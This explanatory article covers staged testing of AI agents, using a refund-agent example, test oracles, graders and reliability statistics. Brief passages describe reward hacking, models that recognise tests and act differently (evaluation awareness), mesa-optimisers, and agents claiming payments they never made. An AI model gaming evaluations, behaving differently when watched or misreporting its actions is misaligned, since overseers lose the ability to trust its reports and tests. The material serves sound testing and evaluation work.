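# Testing complex AI systems before deployment: unit tests, small-scale trials and virtual environments

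## Why complex software is tested in stages

Testing before deployment means running a system under controlled conditions to find its faults before people depend on it. Software engineers usually do this in stages. They check individual components first, then the components joined together. After that they may run the whole system in a simulation, where its actions have no real effect, and then let a small share of real users try it while everyone else stays on the old version. Developers of self-driving cars and AI models follow much the same sequence. Each stage takes time and money and still misses some mistakes, but some arithmetic shows why several stages are better than one.

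### Faults, failures and tests

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that people often call "bugs". A fault is a defect in a system. An error is a wrong internal state that the fault produces once something activates it. A failure occurs when that wrong state makes the system's external behavior incorrect. Faults can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

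Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software tools, to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order in a database, decides whether to give a refund, and if so uses a payment tool to send the money. The lookup component has a fault: it leaves earlier refunds out of the record it returns. This has no effect until a customer who has already received a refund writes again about the same order. The agent then works from a record that shows no refund (the error) and pays again (the failure). If the payment tool rejects duplicate payments, the error doesn't lead to a failure, but the fault remains and the shop may never discover it.

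Calling the second payment wrong means judging it against a specification, a description of what the system should do. Avižienis and colleagues recognize two kinds of failure: the system may depart from its specification, or the specification may describe the intended function badly. If the shop's written rules don't cover second requests, the agent can follow them exactly and still pay twice, and no check against those rules will catch the error.

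*Software Testing*, a chapter of the software engineering reference guide SWEBOK, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite domain, to verify that it behaves as expected. An older SWEBOK wording also requires that someone has specified the expected behaviour. Customers can phrase a complaint to the refund agent in endless ways, so a thousand test messages are only a sample, and each message needs a right answer to compare with the agent's response.

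### The expected cost of a fault

The damage to expect from a fault depends on how often the system fails per use (*p*), how many uses go by before someone stops it (*n*), and how much harm each failure does (*h*):

expected cost = *p* × *n* × *h*

Suppose the double-refund fault occurs once in 1,000 requests, each wrong payment costs $80, and the shop takes five days to notice and switch the agent off. The agent handles 50,000 requests in that time, so it makes 50 wrong payments and the shop loses $4,000.

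Reliability engineers already make a similar split. Google Cloud engineers rank the risks to an online service by estimating the time to detect a problem, the time to repair it, the time between failures and the impact on users. For a given volume of traffic, the detection and repair times determine *n*, and the time between failures is another way to express *p*.

Each of the usual safeguards mainly reduces one factor. Testing the parts lets developers remove faults before release, which lowers the number of failures per use. Small-scale trials limit the number of uses a fault can affect. Virtual environments, which are simulated worlds or sets of tools and users, lower the harm per failure, because a simulated payment tool moves no money. The results for the refund case below use made-up but plausible figures for how well each safeguard works.

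| Situation | Failures per use | Uses before the stop | Harm per failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | $80 | $4,000 |
| Tests of the parts prevent nine failures in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | $80 | $400 |
| Trial on 1% of requests | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | $80 | $40 |
| Virtual environment | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | $0 | $0 |

The zero in the last row is a little misleading, because a virtual environment makes failures harmless only while the agent is inside it. After release each wrong payment costs $80 again, so the simulation helps the shop only if somebody sees the failure there and removes the fault. The cost of a fault over a system's life is therefore the sum of *p* × *n* × *h* over every stage, and a sensible sequence of stages keeps at least one factor small in each. In simulation *h* is close to zero, so engineers can provoke thousands of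 failures. In a trial the harm is real but *n* is small. At full release *n* and *h* are both large, and only a low *p* keeps the cost down.

The trial also has a drawback that its row doesn't show. Its 500 requests will produce half a failure on average, so it will more likely than not end before anyone has seen the fault.

The shop also cannot calculate the combined savings from several safeguards as if each caught faults independently of the others. If the specification does not cover second requests, the engineer who writes the test, the engineer who builds the simulation and the clerk who watches the trial may all judge by the same incomplete rule and miss the same fault.

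### The cost of late repair

The formula leaves out the cost of fixing the fault. For decades that cost was a standard argument for early testing. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to fix the later engineers find them, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the rising cost curve famous. Late fixes cost more because one changed sentence in the requirements can mean hundreds of changed lines of code, plus new test cases and manual pages. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as doing so during requirements and design. They had added the word "often" deliberately. For small, noncritical systems they gave a ratio nearer 5 to 1, and they thought that good architecture, which confines most fixes to small modules, could flatten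 the curve even for large critical systems.

The evidence behind the curve is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues searched the literature for *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found nine sources with data from real projects. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book or to related work. One later paper had listed nine references as studies of the cost of errors, but only one used real project data, and several were invented teaching examples. In a popular textbook version, correcting an error costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online file that checks such claims, traces these ratios to 1981 course notes from an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" and reports little evidence that the institute existed. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter *Computer Things* that the institute's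 study, the supposed source of a much-copied chart, does not exist.

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect entered the product and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task by the number of defects it dealt with. A coding mistake took a median of 10 minutes to resolve at code review, 13 at system test and 16 at acceptance test, when users try the product. A mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes at the first review, 33 at integration test and 24 at system test. Times varied so much within each phase that nearly all of these differences were statistically indistinguishable from noise. The one exception was a threefold increase. Times for the slowest tenth of repairs did not rise steeply either.

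The study is good evidence against Boehm's claim as a universal law, but it leaves open how much a late repair costs in a large system after release. Its data stop before delivery, whereas Boehm's famous factor of 100 concerns repairs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that older reports had already shown 40-fold and even 100-fold increases before delivery, so the effect should have been visible. That is a fair reply, but the study still didn't measure any repairs in released software. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and about two months, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a method with heavy early review that the employer of two of the researchers developed and promotes. Boehm and Basili had already allowed for a much lower ratio in small systems, but the study didn't find even a fivefold rise.

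The case for staged testing does not depend on the answer to that question, because the harm a defect causes is separate from the cost of repairing it. Correcting the refund agent's lookup might take an engineer an hour on either the first day or the fiftieth, but the wrong payments add up at $800 a day. Boehm and Basili also distinguished harm from repair when they described a commercial billing system in which losses from defects in operation, such as lost sales and litigation, roughly equal the whole cost of developing and maintaining the software.

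In an extreme case, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had stopped using one function of its order router in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped this function once a customer's order was filled, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight reused the old function's activation flag for new code, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server the flag switched on the old function, which kept sending orders without counting how many had already been filled.

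The fault would have been easy to repair. By the SEC's account, a retest in 2005 could have exposed it, and a second look at the deployment could have averted the whole event. The defective code processed only 212 customer orders, at an average loss of about $2.2 million each. A staged release lowers *n* only if real use also arrives in stages. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27, but the trading programme that the code served was not due to open until August 1, so Knight can have learned little from the staging about how its servers would handle the programme's orders.

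Knight was also slow to stop the router because it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its staff tried to fix the router while it kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. In an SEC (2013) press release, Daniel Hawke of the SEC's enforcement division urged brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. A cap on the router's total orders would have lowered *h* whatever the fault was, and the refund shop could cap the agent's daily payments for the same reason.

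### Optimised learners

Programmers wrote the rules in Knight's router, including the one that went wrong, but nobody wrote the rules the refund agent's model uses to decide who gets money back. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how such models are usually made. Developers specify an objective function, which scores how well the system does what they want, and a learning algorithm, which searches through possible settings of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Typically the algorithm runs the model on examples, computes the score, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it, and repeats this a huge number of times. An optimised learner is a system whose behaviour comes from such a process.

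A trained model can have faults too, but they may not have a single location. In conventional code, an engineer can point to the line that drops earlier refunds from the lookup. If the model is too generous with customers who write angrily, that tendency may be spread over a great many parameters. Engineers then correct it with further training or different instructions, either of which can change the model's behaviour in cases it had handled well.

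Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a system that an optimiser has produced from a system that is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to reach some objective of its own. They call the second kind a mesa-optimiser and warn that safety properties of the training process may not carry over to it. They claim that the difference lies in a system's internal structure and not in its input-output behaviour, which makes it hard to test for, because ordinary tests check only inputs and outputs. An optimiser produced the refund agent, but a good score on test messages doesn't show whether the agent is itself an optimiser.

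Testers of ordinary software can usually make two assumptions that are harder to make about systems that learn. One is that somebody can state the correct output. This is easy for the lookup, since the record either contains the earlier refund or it doesn't. But suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived two days after the birthday it was meant for, and the shop's policy allows "reasonable discretion" for late gifts. Two experienced clerks might decide differently, so the tester has no agreed answer to check against. Whatever decides whether an output is correct is called a test oracle, and for much of what the agent does, the oracle has to be a person's judgement or another model's. The developers faced the same problem earlier, when they had to choose an objective function to stand in for good decisions. A learner can score well on such a function without making good decisions, which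 researchers call reward hacking.

The other assumption is that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Ordinary software sometimes violates this assumption. The SWEBOK chapter notes that a complex nondeterministic system may react differently to the same input, and Knight's eighth server ran different code from the other seven. Engineers can look for such causes because each is a difference in code, timing or stored data. A learned model can also behave differently because of the test itself. Its input includes everything in the message and the order record, and test cases often contain recognisable signs, such as customers called Jane Doe and orders for exactly $100. If the model can recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, its decisions may come to depend on that recognition, even though the code contains no branch for it that a reviewer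 could find.

Both difficulties arise with the model in the middle of the refund agent. The lookup and the payment tool on either side of it are ordinary programs with right answers, so engineers can test them like any other software.

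## Testing the parts, alone and joined

One of the ordinary programs inside the refund agent is a short function that calculates the most the agent may refund on an order. It takes what the customer paid, subtracts earlier refunds and caps the result at $200, because the shop wants a clerk to approve anything larger. Engineers check a function like this with unit tests, which run one component in isolation and automatically compare its output with an expected result. This method is harder to apply to the model.

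### A unit test, step by step

Programmers usually write a unit test in three steps, which they call arrange, act and assert. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, cite research that found this pattern in 77% of unit tests in the Java language. A test of the refund limit might look like this in Python:

```
def test_subtracts_earlier_refund():
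    orders = FakeOrders(paid=120, refunded=80)   # arrange
    limit = refund_limit("A17", orders)          # act
    assert limit == 40                           # assert
```

The arrange line sets up a stand-in for the order database, containing one $120 order, of which the shop has already refunded $80. The act line calls the function. The assert line compares the result with $40, the answer an engineer calculated by hand. If the function returns anything else, the test fails and the engineer knows which component to look at.

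A stand-in, also called a mock or a test double, replaces an outside service with a few lines of code that return a fixed reply. It lets the test run in milliseconds without a network, and it can simulate situations that are hard to arrange with a real database, such as a connection that drops halfway. It can also record how other code calls it. With a stand-in for the payment tool, the engineer can check that the agent's code called the tool exactly once and for $40, which the code's return value might not show. In research that Hasan and colleagues cite, other kinds of assertion missed half of the defects that such checks found.

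One case proves little, so engineers run the same test on a list of inputs, chosen to include the places where the rule changes:

| Customer paid | Earlier refunds | Expected limit |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $0 | $120 |
| $120 | $80 | $40 |
| $120 | $120 | $0 |
| $350 | $0 | $200 |
| No such order | – | An error |

The last row is a negative test, which checks that the function fails in the right way. The function should distinguish a limit of $0 from a missing order because they call for different replies to the customer. Whenever someone edits the function, the whole list runs again in under a second and shows any case that has stopped working. Knight Capital skipped this kind of retest in 2005, when it moved the counter in its order router.

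### The same test on the model's decision

Suppose the birthday present that arrived two days late cost $60, and the engineer thinks a $15 refund is about right. The arrange step is much as before, with a stand-in order and the customer's message. The act step sends both to the model. In the assert step, the engineer writes that the reply must be "We have refunded $15." The test fails on the first run because the model writes "You'll get $15 back."

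A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same message can lead to many different replies. The engineer can remove the differences in wording by having the model return its decision in a fixed form, with fields for the verdict and the amount. But the amount may still vary, and some runs may give the customer nothing.

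Most models have a setting called temperature that controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely continuation. Hasan and colleagues recommend zero for debugging, because failures are then easier to trace to the engineer's own code, but they also cite evidence that commercially hosted models' outputs still vary at low temperatures. And if the shop runs the agent at a higher temperature for customers, it has tested a different configuration from the one it uses. The engineer therefore has to run the case repeatedly at the normal setting and count the results, and rarer failures take more runs to detect.

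If 70 runs out of 100 give the customer $15 and 30 give nothing, the engineer knows that the model is inconsistent but not which group is wrong. The shop could fix the test by writing a rule that customers get back a quarter of the price of a late present, but a few lines of ordinary code could then apply that rule without a model. The shop uses a model largely for the cases that nobody has written a rule for.

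### The test oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. The problem is older than modern AI. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, such as one that calculates a number nobody knows in advance. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) argue that learned systems make the problem harder because their output varies by design.

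In conventional machine learning, developers get an oracle from data. They collect examples that people have labelled with the right answer, train the system on some and test it on the rest. The shop could do this with 5,000 past decisions by its clerks. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) points out that the data then serves as the oracle even where it misrepresents the problem. If the clerks were too hard on customers who wrote in poor English, an agent that treats these customers fairly will score worse than one that copies the clerks.

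According to *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, any oracle can miss a fault or raise a false alarm over correct behaviour. The essay therefore treats an oracle as a tool that helps testers decide but sometimes misleads them. Testers of learned systems have several such tools, each of which misses different faults.

The simplest is a property check. The engineer may not know the right refund for a late present, but does know that it can't exceed the refund limit, that the order must exist, and that the reply must not contain another customer's address. Code can easily check these properties on any number of messages without a clerk. But an agent can pass every check and still decide badly, for example by refusing every customer. Code can often enforce these properties as well as check them. If the payment tool rejects any refund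 above the limit, the shop no longer depends on the model to respect it.

Metamorphic tests compare the outputs for two related inputs. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the agent gives a refund. The engineer then adds the sentence "We have just repainted the kitchen" and sends the message again. The decision must not change. If it does, at least one of the two decisions was wrong, though the engineer can't tell which from this test alone. The same method works for changing the customer's name or reversing the order of two complaints. Other changes should move the decision in a known direction. For example, adding a photograph of the crack should never make a refund less likely.

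Marijan and Gotlieb describe a 2017 experiment in which inserting irrelevant sentences cut a reading-comprehension system's score from 75% to 36%. The result shows that a system can score well on average and still be very sensitive to text that shouldn't affect it. The figures don't predict how often a remark about a kitchen would change a refund, because the researchers wrote the sentences to mislead and the system was far weaker than current models.

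In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues turned this idea into CheckList, a general method for testing language software. A tester lists the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes three types of test for each: simple examples with obvious answers, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should shift the output in a known direction. A company team using CheckList found new faults in a commercial system for judging whether a text is positive or negative, even though the team had already tested it extensively. The models in that work mostly gave each text a single label, but the refund agent takes a series of actions, and an irrelevant sentence might disturb any of them.

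Seca lists 21 such relations for machine learning, among them shuffling the order of the inputs and adding uninformative ones. He separates properties that the algorithm must have, where a violation reveals a fault in the program, from properties that users merely expect, where a violation reveals a gap between what the program does and what people want from it. Nearly every relation for the refund agent is of the second kind. A sentence about a funeral has no bearing on a cracked kettle, but it might reasonably affect a decision about a late suit, so someone has to judge which sentences are irrelevant. Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes, so an agent that wrongly refuses both versions of the kettle complaint passes.

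The engineer can also compare two systems, such as the current model and its proposed replacement, on the same 1,000 messages. If they agree on 940, a clerk needs to check only the other 60. This works well for finding unclear cases. Seca describes researchers who trained several image classifiers, measured how much their predictions diverged on each picture, and so found ambiguous labels. But a disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, and agreement may only mean that both made the same mistake. Marijan and Gotlieb trace the concern about shared mistakes to work from 1986 on separately written versions of a program. It seems at least as serious for two language models that learned from much the same text.

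### AI models and people as graders

A grader is a program or AI model that serves as the test oracle. An AI grader receives the customer's message, the agent's reply and a list of criteria in plain language, such as "the reply gives a reason that matches the shop's policy", and returns a score. Hasan and colleagues give an example from an agent that searches for résumés. The grader checks that the output names the right company and no other, and the test passes if the score reaches 0.7. Exact comparison would not work here because a correct output can be worded in many ways.

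The method costs more than ordinary unit testing because the grader has to read the whole context as well as the reply. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top model. At that rate the shop would pay about $790 a day to grade all 10,000 requests, or about $40 to grade 500 of them. Graders are also unreliable. They tend to favour longer answers and answers by the same model, and when they compare two answers, the result can depend on which comes first. A model trained against such a grader may learn to exploit these biases.

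The shop can measure a grader's reliability by having clerks judge a sample of the same decisions. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and the grader flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It flags 18 mistakes and 49 correct decisions, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms. Raising the passing score for replies would catch more mistakes but also produce more false alarms. The shop has to set the balance based on how serious a missed mistake would be and how much time its clerks have.

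People aren't a perfect oracle either. When Hasan and colleagues sorted tests by the component each checked, two raters with at least ten years in industry agreed only moderately at first. Their agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.87 after a third rater settled the conflicts. Judging whether a refund for a late birthday present is fair is surely no easier. The shop can at least have its clerks review the cases where their judgment helps most. Marijan and Gotlieb describe a method called DeepGini, which sends people the cases where a model gives several answers similar probabilities. However, developers must run every test before they can rank the cases, and the method ranks the model's confident mistakes last.

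### Why code coverage means little here

Engineers use code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that at least one test runs, to find untested code. If no test of the refund limit uses an order above $200, the line that applies the cap never runs, and the coverage report shows the gap. A line can still be wrong even if a test runs it.

A neural network has almost no branches of this kind. Its program performs much the same series of multiplications and additions for every input, and its parameters determine whether the system grants or refuses a refund. A single test message can therefore execute nearly every line and produce a near-perfect coverage report while leaving most of the network's behaviour untested.

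Researchers tried to measure something closer to the network's behaviour. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Marijan and Gotlieb report that testers can easily find a set of inputs that activates every unit, yet trivial changes to an input can still fool the network. The network's decision depends on combinations of units, which are far too numerous to test. Researchers later examined pairs of units, or how units in neighbouring layers influence each other, but again there were too many combinations.

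The shop may do better to count the situations that its tests cover. Eight kinds of complaint, five order states, four languages and three price bands make 480 combinations, and a manager can read a list of the untested ones. The list includes only distinctions that somebody thought of.

Another approach, mutation testing, checks the tests themselves by breaking the system on purpose. An engineer might change a minus sign to a plus in the refund limit and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are too weak. Marijan and Gotlieb describe versions for neural networks that put faults into the training data, retrain the model and count how many of the damaged models the tests detect, though they doubt that these artificial faults resemble real ones. For an agent, engineers can do something similar with less work by deleting one line of the model's instructions and running the tests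 again.

### Where developers put their tests

Hasan and colleagues examined how developers of AI agents divide their testing effort. In June 2025, they searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and selected 39 popular frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with them. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications contained 110,891. The researchers sampled 377 of the framework tests and 382 of the application tests, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points, and manually sorted them by the component each one tested.

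| Component under test | Share of framework tests | Share of application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, workflows, outputs and logs, and limits such as guardrails | 65% | 75.6% |
| Of these, tools and similar resources alone | 29.7% | 39% |
| The model and its planning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

The study's main figure, that deterministic parts such as tools and workflows account for more than 70% of the testing effort, is roughly the average of the two numbers in the top row. That row is slightly broader than this description, since it includes outputs that a model may have written. Even so, the model's share is much smaller. In older machine-learning software, according to the study, tests of the model made up 24 to 30% of the total. The newer techniques were also rare. AI graders appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and in none of the framework tests, and fewer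 than 1% of tests in either sample fixed the temperature.

Unit tests work best on components with right answers, so this pattern need not mean that developers neglect the part most likely to surprise them. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers put their effort into parts whose behaviour they can control and observe. Harm also happens through the tools, since a bad decision by the refund agent has no effect until the payment tool acts on it. Finally, the study counted only unit tests in files with a conventional name, so a team that runs its agent through a thousand sample conversations every week in a separate evaluation script would appear to hardly test its model.

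Developers also test the software around the model by replacing the model with a stand-in. The engineer writes a fixed reply, "refund $40", and checks that the payment tool receives one order for $40. More usefully, the engineer can write "refund $4,000" and check that the limit blocks it. This test has no bearing on the model's 5%, but it shows what would happen if the model made an absurd decision, and the result still holds if the shop changes models next year.

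That defence is weaker for prompts, the written instructions that tell the model what to do. The company that supplies the model presumably tests it, but nobody outside the shop will test the shop's prompt. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the risk with an imaginary home assistant that turns on the lights when someone complains of the dark. After the supplier quietly updates the model, the assistant sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. The developer's code hasn't changed, and tests that expect a fixed string don't help. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of standard prompts with descriptions of acceptable output, and running it against every new model version. A prompt may be only a page long, so it doesn't need a third of the tests, but 1% is hard to defend unless those teams are checking their prompts somewhere else.

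### Joining the parts

The function that calculates the refund limit passes all five of its tests, but the agent still pays some customers twice. The engineer wrote the stand-in for the database to supply the earlier refund in each test. The real lookup omits that refund, so in use the function returns a limit of $120 when only $40 remains.

An integration test checks that components work correctly when joined. Here it would connect the function to the real lookup and a practice database, request the limit for the same order, get $120 and fail. Every stand-in contains an assumption about the component it replaces, and integration tests check those assumptions. If the refund function outputs amounts in dollars and the payment tool reads them as cents, each can pass its own tests while customers receive a hundredth of what the shop owes them.

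An agent may report that it has made a payment without having called the payment tool, and Hasan and colleagues found developers discussing how hard it is to tell real tool use from an invented result. An integration test should therefore look for the payment in the practice ledger and ignore the agent's report. When such a test fails, the cause may be the model or an outside service that has changed its data format. Rerunning the test with a fixed model reply helps to separate the two, because a failure that remains can't come from the model.

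Even when every join is correct, small error rates add up over a long task. If a complicated request takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently of each other, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of such requests contain at least one failed step. For 99% of the requests to go through without one, each step would have to fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

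The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful. A message in heavy dialect that confuses the model at one step will probably confuse it at the next, so failures are concentrated in fewer requests. The success rate would be 99% if every step failed on the same requests, and 80% if no two steps failed on the same request. The true rate lies between these limits if each step has a 1% failure rate in the joined system. Tests of single steps may not measure that rate, because they usually supply correct input, whereas in the joined system step seven has to work with whatever step six produced.

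A failed step doesn't always ruin the request, since the agent may notice the mistake and try again. If it always notices, and the second attempt fails independently 1% of the time, the failure rate per step drops to 1 in 10,000 and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 99.8%. But retries can also cause failures. If the payment tool times out after sending the money, an agent that tries again pays twice, unless the tool recognises the repeated request. Testing the agent or the tool alone is unlikely to reveal this problem.

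Integration tests can also miss a fault because they never reach the state that triggers it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, describes such a fault in Claude Code, its programming assistant. On March 26 engineers released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a mistake, it also cleared the reasoning at every later turn, and the assistant kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The fault came from the interaction between the product, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. To trigger the fault, a test would have had to leave a session idle for more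 than an hour, or simulate the wait, and then continue for several turns. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

### Changing one part of a learned system

When engineers replace the lookup with a faster one that returns identical records, they don't have to retest the refund limit, because the function still receives the same input. They have less protection with a learned model, because it mixes all its inputs to reach an output. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the problem as "changing anything changes everything". If developers add an input, remove one or change how its values are distributed, and then retrain, the weight that the model gives to every other input may shift. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect. An improvement to one part can therefore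 make the whole system worse, and developers can't find out by testing that part alone.

The refund shop probably doesn't retrain its model, so the parameters stay fixed, but the parts still interact through the text the model reads. For example, an engineer might improve the lookup so that the order record also shows the dispatch date. The lookup passes all its tests, but the model now reads that the birthday present left the warehouse on time, so it attributes the delay to the courier and starts refusing refunds it used to give.

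Another fault in Claude Code had this form. To make a new model less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and the change went out on April 16. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, deleting lines of the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two different models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The line had made the assistant worse at programming, which Anthropic attributed to its combination with other changes to the prompt.

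InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to an evaluation suite that was too narrow to detect a drop of that size. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, though the symptoms match closely. Her method did not require knowing the right answer to any task. A shop could similarly track how often its refund agent looks up the order before deciding, and investigate when the share falls. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model.

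### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that the Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the software that runs the models, not to the models' parameters.

From August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. The multiplication rule helps explain how a small rate can affect so many people. At a constant 0.8%, with each request independent, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted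 message after 45 requests. In practice the requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

On August 25 a configuration mistake introduced a different fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A property check can catch this without reference answers, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process.

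The remaining fault was much harder to find. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that on one type of chip, Google's TPU, the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision and so gave different answers for which word was most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and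 wrong ones on the TPU. Comparing two systems works unusually well here because the same calculation should give nearly the same result on any chip.

Before these releases, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and a trial on a small group. It gives several reasons why these checks didn't reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss it. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, and together the symptoms looked like random variation. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised to use more sensitive ones and run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

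An evaluation run on separate servers may never trigger a routing fault. Even on the production servers, only about four of a benchmark's 500 questions would have gone to the wrong machines at the original rate of 0.8%, and four worse answers are hard to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

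## How much a passed test proves

Suppose the engineer runs the refund agent through 100 test conversations and finds nothing wrong. The agent may be nearly perfect, or it may fail in 2% of conversations and have passed by luck. An agent with that failure rate has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing all 100. A clean run limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

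### The limit after a clean run

Let *p* again be the probability that the agent fails in one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineer looks for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

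*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. It is 3% after 100 clean conversations and 0.3% after 1,000.

The same equation gives the number of runs the engineer needs to catch a fault. If the agent mishandles a certain complaint in 5% of runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To support a claim that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. That is three days of its traffic, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000 the agent would still make one mistake a day.

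The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two, so a test with one failure in 30,000 conversations only supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,300. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 conversations to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

A manager may care more about whether the system will fail in future use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the probability for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the probability that the program runs for a further period *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 30,000 conversations without a failure, such an observer should expect an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000, and a one-in-four chance in the next day's 10,000.

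### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund agent. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even this rate would mean about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure to support it, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

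Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

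Littlewood and Strigini found that other grounds for confidence, such as a team's good record, help only modestly. If nine earlier products from the same team all met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the tenth will do so at 10/11, or about 91%. This assumes that the products are alike, which software products often aren't. A short test also adds little to a strong belief. Engineers who have tested a system for only 1,000 hours can claim an even chance that it will survive a million only if they essentially believed this before they began.

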